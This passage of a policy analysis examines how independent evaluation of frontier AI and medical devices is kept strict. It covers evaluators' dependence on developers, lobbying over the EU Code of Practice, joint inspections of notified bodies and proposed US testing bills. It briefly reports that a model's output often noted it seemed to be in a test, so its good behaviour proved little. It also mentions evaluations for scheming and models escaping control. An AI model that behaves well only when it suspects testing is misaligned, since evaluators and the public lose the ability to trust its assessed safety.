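Even external evaluators who refuse fees depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model and for time to test it. METR had about three weeks with early versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before Anthropic released the model in February 2026. Both periods are shorter than the 20 business days suggested in the EU's code of practice.

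Apollo tested the model briefly but gave no formal assessment. According to Anthropic's system card, the model's output often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour proved little. Apollo decided it would need substantial further experiments. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed this, but it also released the model.

Evaluators also rely on developers for facts they can't check. For its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR received access to the model's reasoning and assurances from OpenAI on matters such as how the company had trained the model. These made the evaluation more informative than a test of the model's answers alone. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. METR disclosed this condition and said it had not applied to any other report on its website.

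METR's use of free computing credits creates a milder dependence, since long tests of a frontier model can be expensive. A developer could make an evaluation smaller by withdrawing the credits, without forbidding any tests.

People also move between developers and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and the UK institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, later joined Anthropic. Former employees know where to look for problems, which is a large advantage in a field this young. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

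None of this proves that developers control what evaluators find. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 in its own system card, which suggests that developers' control is not complete. They probably influence the benchmark less directly. A method becomes normal practice only if evaluators can use it repeatedly, so tests that fit into three weeks and need only access to the model will spread, while tests that take two months or require training data will remain rare, even if they are better. Developers can therefore shape the state of the art through the time and access they give evaluators, without asking anyone to change a conclusion.

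### What changed in the Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice, but developers had better access to them than anyone else. The Commission received about 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. Only developers of general-purpose models were invited to special workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* that the large companies used this access to weaken the code. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes their conclusion that these companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process".

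Readers can check part of this claim against the drafts. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the risks on which developers were to base their assessments. The third, from March 2025, moved it to a list of additional risks they could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act protested. In the final code, developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for possible systemic risks, but the code names only four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

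This change spared developers some work, as we would expect if regulated firms had lobbied for it. But it could also be defended on legal grounds, because the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, and small, simple models can discriminate too. The four remaining risks also resemble those that frontier safety researchers already study, so the preferences of a narrow expert community would explain the result equally well. Minutes of the workshops might show which explanation is right.

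Developers didn't get everything they wanted. Google and Meta publicly criticised the draft code in early 2025, but the final version still requires outside evaluators and risk tiers defined in advance.

### Small firms and the people affected

A demanding benchmark can keep out small competitors even if nobody intended that. An evaluation that costs €1 million is 5% of revenue for a company with revenue of €20 million, but 0.001% for one with €100 billion. This matters less for frontier models, because any company that can afford to train one can probably afford to test it. It matters more for a small company selling hiring software, particularly if customers expect the same certificates that large cloud providers hold.

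Large companies can bring their internal policies to a standards committee as a first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standardisation for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the closer a standard is to a company's own policy, the easier it is for that company to comply. A small firm without a written policy then has to write one that matches its competitor's.

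Small firms and consumers have some influence over the formal standards. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer body ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The EU pays ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, but these grants cover standards in every field, from toys to machinery. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the AI committee's documents.

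The AI Act also created an Advisory Forum with balanced membership from industry, small firms, civil society and academia, which the Commission must consult before it requests AI standards. The forum came too late for the Commission's two current requests, which were issued long before the forum's second meeting on 16 November 2026 (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*).

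In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standardisation. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the law would strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and give everyone free access to standards developed under EU law. SMEUnited, an association of small businesses, objects in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation.

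The proposal would also let interim documents support conformity before a full standard is ready. That could shorten the standards gap, but who writes those documents would matter more, since they could gain legal weight earlier. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal.

People affected by informal benchmarks generally have no comparable role in setting them. No patient group co-wrote the notified bodies' AI questionnaire, and job applicants don't take part when a company and its consultant decide how accurate a hiring tool should be. Free access to harmonised standards won't help them if the required level of performance is recorded only in an assessor's files.

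### Can anyone else write the rules?

The best reply to these concerns is that practitioners have the knowledge, and rules written without them don't work. The Commission uses this argument to object to its own conflict rules, and it is right that excluding every AI provider would be a mistake. Smart-card makers helped write the attack table that their own products can fail. Developers and evaluators invented most of the tests that the Code of Practice now expects, and a committee with no experience of those tests could easily require something impossible or useless.

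This is a reason to give practitioners a seat, but not to hide who employs them. An engineer's knowledge is just as useful when everyone knows that three of her colleagues also sit on the committee. However, an employee may be less willing to criticise her own company's proposal if the minutes will name her. Committees could address this by publishing affiliations, proposals and reasons for decisions without attributing remarks to individuals.

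The argument is also stronger for methods than for thresholds. Engineers know best how to measure the rate at which a face recognition system wrongly flags older women at a stadium. Whether one error in 2,000 is acceptable depends partly on what happens to the women who are wrongly flagged, and those women may know more about that than the engineers do.

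## What has kept informal benchmarks strict and consistent?

Medical devices have the longest record of attempts to keep assessors strict, because the PIP breast implant scandal forced European authorities to act before they could change the law. In February 2012 the Commission and member states agreed on a plan that relied mainly on existing powers. Its most important part was a new kind of inspection in which foreign experts helped examine the notified bodies.

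### Joint inspections

Until then, each country supervised its notified bodies alone. An authority with one or two of them had little to compare them with and may have hesitated to close a local company. According to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014), notified bodies acknowledged that they differed in how deeply they examined clinical evidence.

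Countries first rechecked their own notified bodies for high-risk devices. By the end of 2012, at least eight countries had ordered corrections or narrowed what a body could assess, and one body had asked to give up its designation. Voluntary joint inspections began in early 2013, in which experts from other countries and the Commission worked alongside the national authority. The European Commission's *PIP Action Plan* counts 25 joint inspections in 23 countries by November 2014.

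Every inspection up to May 2014 found faults, between 5 and 20 for each notified body. In about half the countries, some faults were major. The most common problems were missing evidence that staff were qualified, superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical evaluations, and poor sampling of technical files for medium-risk devices.

Clinica's *Notified bodies dropping like flies* (2013) reports that by October 2013 the inspections had led to at least two removals of designation, two suspensions and two voluntary withdrawals, as well as reductions in scope, of which nobody seems to have published a full count. The industry association MedTech Europe (2018) counted 87 notified bodies in 2012 and 59 in 2018. Authorities probably removed only a few of these 28. The Swiss regulator's notice *Intensified surveillance of medical devices* explains that some bodies chose to stop certifying devices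 as the requirements became stricter.

The effect on unannounced visits to factories is easier to see. Notified bodies had long been able to make them, but only 5 of the 22 that joint teams inspected in the first year had done so. Another 14 had written such visits into their contracts or certificates but never made one. In September 2013 the Commission recommended random unannounced visits. It also recommended comparing a maker's purchases of critical raw materials with its output, the check that could have exposed PIP. By April 2014 most of the 42 notified bodies at a meeting in Brussels had carried out unannounced visits or were starting trials.

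It is harder to tell whether products became safer. Clinica's *More Notified Bodies Bite The Dust* asked this when the number of bodies had fallen to 58, and still no study seems to separate the effect of the inspections from that of other changes.

#### The permanent system

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) made joint inspections compulsory for designating a notified body. One of the first five ended in a refusal. The 2017 medical device regulation then made the system permanent:

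1. The applicant applies to its national authority, which writes a preliminary report.
2. A joint team, normally one expert from the Commission and two from other countries, reviews the application and visits the applicant with the national authority.
3. The applicant corrects the faults, and the joint team gives an opinion on whether the country should designate it.
4. MDCG, the group of national authorities, makes a recommendation, and the country decides.

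The regulation also requires a complete re-assessment of every notified body at set intervals, again with a joint team. Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)* shows that the Commission can change those intervals without new legislation. Countries must report on their monitoring every year and publish a summary.

Between these re-assessments, national authorities supervise notified bodies without direct central oversight. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the device regulations concludes that notified bodies are still less consistent than legislators intended. More companies disagreed than agreed that the new law had made assessments more uniform. Their answers may partly reflect frustration with cost and delay, but the result is plausible because an inspector who checks staff files and procedures can find an incompetent assessor, while two competent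 assessors may still disagree about whether detecting 84% of wrist fractures is enough.

The AI Act lets the Commission investigate a notified body whose competence is in doubt, but it doesn't require a joint inspection before designation. The closest equivalent for frontier models is the AI Office's proposed system for scoring evaluators, which is still provisional.

### Peer review among cybersecurity certifiers

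Under the EUCC, the EU cybersecurity certification scheme that covers smart cards, a certification body that issues certificates at the "high" assurance level must undergo a peer assessment at least every five years by assessors from certification bodies in other countries. The national authorities that supervise certifiers also review one another. The European Commission lists support for peer assessment among the tasks of the ECCG, the group of national authorities that endorses the scheme's technical documents.

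Review by certifiers from other countries mainly addresses inconsistency. These reviewers can tell whether a laboratory was too generous in calling an attacker an "expert", which an ordinary auditor would struggle to judge. They can also review confidential material, since they already handle similar secrets.

The weakness of peer assessment is that reviewers have a reason to be lenient, because they may be under review themselves the next year. The EUCC has applied only since February 2025, so it is too early to know how often its peer assessments change anything.

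AI evaluators have tried something similar. They reviewed each other's assessments at a Commission workshop in 2025, and national institutes have run joint tests. But these exercises were occasional, and an evaluator that did badly in one would not have lost permission to work.

### Rules for the benchmark itself

Inspections can't produce consistent verdicts if assessors have no common bar to apply. Suppose notified bodies wanted to turn their questions about wrist-fracture software into such a bar. Five rules would help:

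- **Publish it.** The text would give a figure, for example that doctors using the software must find at least 88% of fractures. One assessor could then no longer quietly accept 84% while another insisted on 91%.
- **Name an owner.** A committee would answer questions, record changes and take the blame for mistakes.
- **Set an expiry date.** The committee would have to review the figure by, say, the end of 2028.
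- **Require reasons for departures.** An assessor who accepted 86% would explain why to the committee. If ten assessors gave the same reason, the committee would know that the benchmark needed changing.
- **Keep a fixed anchor.** The committee could raise the figure as products improved, but never below the original 88%, however poor the latest product was.

If the benchmark lapsed on its expiry date, a slow committee would leave assessors without a benchmark, and makers would have a reason to delay the committee's work. It would be safer to keep the old figure as a minimum while the committee explains publicly why it has no replacement.

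The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance, *Requirements relating to notified bodies* (2025), already follows some of these rules. It is public and has an owner, and its fifth revision includes a table of the questions that changed. Its questions come from problems that came up in joint assessments, so what inspectors find in one country becomes guidance for every country. It has no expiry date, though, and mostly concerns how notified bodies work rather than how well a device must perform.

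Publishing guidance doesn't guarantee that people will find it clear. MDCG has issued more than 100 documents since 2017, but only about 40% of respondents to the Commission's public consultation thought its guidance brought legal clarity. A benchmark's owner also needs staff and the power to decide. Countries use an informal procedure to settle whether borderline products count as medical devices, but it takes 347 days on average, and few countries take part because the outcome isn't binding.

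Under the EUCC, assessors need a national authority's approval to depart from a listed document, which is stricter than requiring them to give reasons. That suits a mature test method. In a younger field, requiring reasons would be enough to make departures visible without stopping assessors from trying something better.

Frontier AI has some of these features. The Code of Practice is public, and Anthropic lists the changes to its policy. OpenAI ties one of its thresholds to a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. But developers and evaluators have no shared list of thresholds with an owner and a review date. A developer that departs from common practice usually gives its reasons only in its own report.

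### Changing who chooses and pays

EU law is meant to keep financial incentives from influencing decisions at a notified body, so the pay of the people who make them can't depend on the results of assessments. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) warns that even a bonus for meeting general targets may be a problem if it rises with the share of products that pass, and it wants joint inspectors to examine a sample of contracts. Staff generally can't assess a former employer for three years, and they can never assess a device they helped design.

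The three-year rule would suit AI evaluators reasonably well. Someone who left OpenAI last year could still test models from Google or Anthropic, so the field would keep their expertise. But rules about individuals don't remove an evaluation company's incentive to keep a client. Anthropic's draft bill for the US Congress wouldn't remove it either. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results".

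The changes in Gujarat went further by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund and repeating some of their measurements. This combination is the best-tested remedy for leniency, but it would be hard to copy for frontier AI.

Random assignment needs several assessors who could each do the job. Few organisations can test a model for scheming, for instance, so a developer could often guess which one it would get. A new evaluator also has to pass security checks and learn the developer's systems, which could use up much of a 20-day test. Some evaluators might decline work that a regulator assigned, particularly those that depend on donors or prefer to choose their own research.

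In a more practical version, developers would pay for evaluations but not choose the evaluators. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer, keep a short list of evaluators for each risk, and appoint one for two years at a time. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year and an evaluation costs €1 million. Repeating a random fifth of the evaluations would raise the total from €20 million to €24 million, or €4.8 million per developer, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

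The repeat tests would matter even if the regulator had only two evaluators to choose from. If an evaluator softened four reports, there would be a 59% chance that a second team would repeat the tests behind at least one of them. The second team would need the same version of the model and a record of the settings, because a different harness could change the score even if the first evaluator had been honest. This approach works for automated tests, but repeating a months-long laboratory trial would cost too much, so a second team could check the trial's design and raw data instead.

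No frontier AI regime works this way yet.

### Government evaluators

A government institute avoids the payment problem because it has no clients. The UK's AI Security Institute uses public money and its own staff to test models from competing developers. It can therefore compare more than 30 models, which no developer could do with its rivals' unreleased products. If it finds something a private evaluator missed, the public has reason to doubt the private result.

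However, the institute depends on developers for access before release and can't make them act on its findings. Governments also have their own interests, and a minister who hopes an AI company will build a data centre may not welcome a report that delays its product. Publishing the results, including those for domestic companies, would reduce this risk.

Legal power to stop a release would make government testing matter more, but only if the testing agency has enough staff. Commenting on a proposed US framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement for approval binds only as far as CAISI, the US testing centre, has the capacity to apply it. If CAISI had two teams and each evaluation took a team eight weeks, it could examine 13 models a year. If developers submitted 20, it would have to shorten the tests or make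 seven wait, and companies would press for shorter tests.

The institute also points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry of assessors. The argument would be weaker for hiring software, which has far more suppliers.

#### The bills in Congress

Three American bills would give the government a larger role. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

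- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing.
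- **The FRONTIER Act**, in its revised form, would also rely on independent verifiers and let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

All three would leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act does the most to prevent leniency, since developers would neither choose nor pay the evaluators. But evaluators who spend years inside one company may start to share its point of view, as TÜV Rheinland's auditors apparently did at PIP. After that scandal, the Commission recommended rotating auditors, and the same rule would make sense here.

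Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, routine testing might not begin until July 2028. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and are still asking experts for comments. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

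Anthropic's draft would let an agency block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This narrow power protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but the agency would need strong evidence to use it, and that evidence might not exist before release.

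Some supporters of regulation are also sceptical of approval before release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode stresses that monitoring has to continue after release, since government approval might make people less vigilant. Helen Toner, quoted in the same article, says that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. A licence that covers only public release would miss those uses, whereas the SAFE AI Act would also require testing before internal use.

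### Private verifiers and assurance levels

Private verifiers would cost the government less and could expand as the number of models grows. According to the *Washington Examiner*'s *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, an earlier draft of the FRONTIER proposal would have had CAISI license them and would have set penalties of $1 million per violation for developers. The industry group NetChoice objected that the audits could expose trade secrets.

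A licence is useful mainly because the government can withdraw it, as authorities did with notified bodies after the PIP scandal. Licensing wouldn't stop developers from shopping among licensed verifiers. In a press release collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes this model, says he wants a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition among New York garages made emissions tests slightly more lenient, so keeping verifiers strict would depend heavily on that accountability. Accountability would work best for failures that appear soon after release, and hardly at all for rare disasters.

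Graded assurance levels help readers tell a brief check from a thorough one. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels for audits of AI companies. The lowest is an audit with limited time and access, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A report that a model "passed" would come with a grade showing how much confidence it deserves. Smart-card certificates already do something similar by showing buyers whether the laboratory simulated a moderate or a highly capable attacker.

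The grades would make differences between assessors easier to see, but they measure how thorough the audit is rather than how safe the model is. A thorough audit can reliably confirm that a company meets its own policy even when that policy is lax.

### What strictness costs

Stricter supervision of notified bodies caused long delays. In December 2020, five months before the new device regulation began to apply, 18 bodies had been designated under it, compared with 49 under the old directives, according to MDCPP's *Overview of NBs at Each Stage of the Process* (2020). By October 2025, the number designated under the new regulation had risen to 51. Designation has taken 1,041 days on average, though recent applicants needed about 745.

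The Commission found that the two longest steps, with medians of 245 and 197 days, come after the joint team has given its views, when the applicant and the national authority finish the corrections and the authority makes its decision. The joint inspections are therefore not the main cause of delay, and national authorities could shorten their part of the process without reducing the role of foreign inspectors.

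The shortage also weakened the reform. Legislators extended the deadline for older devices to meet the new rules to December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones. Patients can therefore still receive implants that notified bodies approved under the old directives, which the EU replaced partly because they were too loose. The Commission also reports that makers have withdrawn some devices for small groups of patients because certification cost too much for the likely sales.

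A shortage of assessors also makes it harder to punish a bad one. When a notified body loses its designation, its clients need a replacement. The French regulator ANSM (2016) asked clients seeking more time to name their new notified body and show that certification had begun, and it considered essential devices case by case. A regulator that excluded one of the few organisations able to test frontier models would face the same difficulty, and developers could then use the code's exception for developers that find no qualified evaluator.

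Finally, a benchmark can become fixed too early. If regulators had made the first biology uplift studies compulsory in 2024, developers might still be grading written plans after researchers had moved on to laboratory trials. Fixing the minimum result but leaving the method open to revision avoids this problem. That is easier for fracture software, where the result is a percentage that any good study can measure, than for a frontier model, where a new method may change what the result means.

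The table shows which problem each safeguard addresses. The entries are judgements, since only the changes in Gujarat have gone through a controlled trial.

| Safeguard | Inconsistency | Leniency | Downward drift | Capture | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint inspections | Partly: competence more than verdicts | Yes | Little | Partly | EU scoring of evaluators proposed |
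| Peer review | Yes | Partly: reviewers may be gentle | Little | Little | Occasional exercises |
| Published benchmark with an owner, an expiry date and reasons for departures | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly: outsiders can object | Public documents, few shared thresholds |
| Fixed anchor | Partly | Little | Yes | Little | A few company thresholds |
| Independent choice of assessor, pooled fees and re-checks | Partly | Yes | Little | Partly | No |
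| Government evaluators | Yes, if one team tests all models | Yes, with enough staff | Partly | Partly | UK and US institutes, mostly voluntary access |
| Licensed private verifiers | Partly | Depends on who chooses and pays | Little | Depends on who writes the criteria | Proposed in US bills |
| Assurance levels | Partly: they show the depth of a check | Little | No | No | Proposed |
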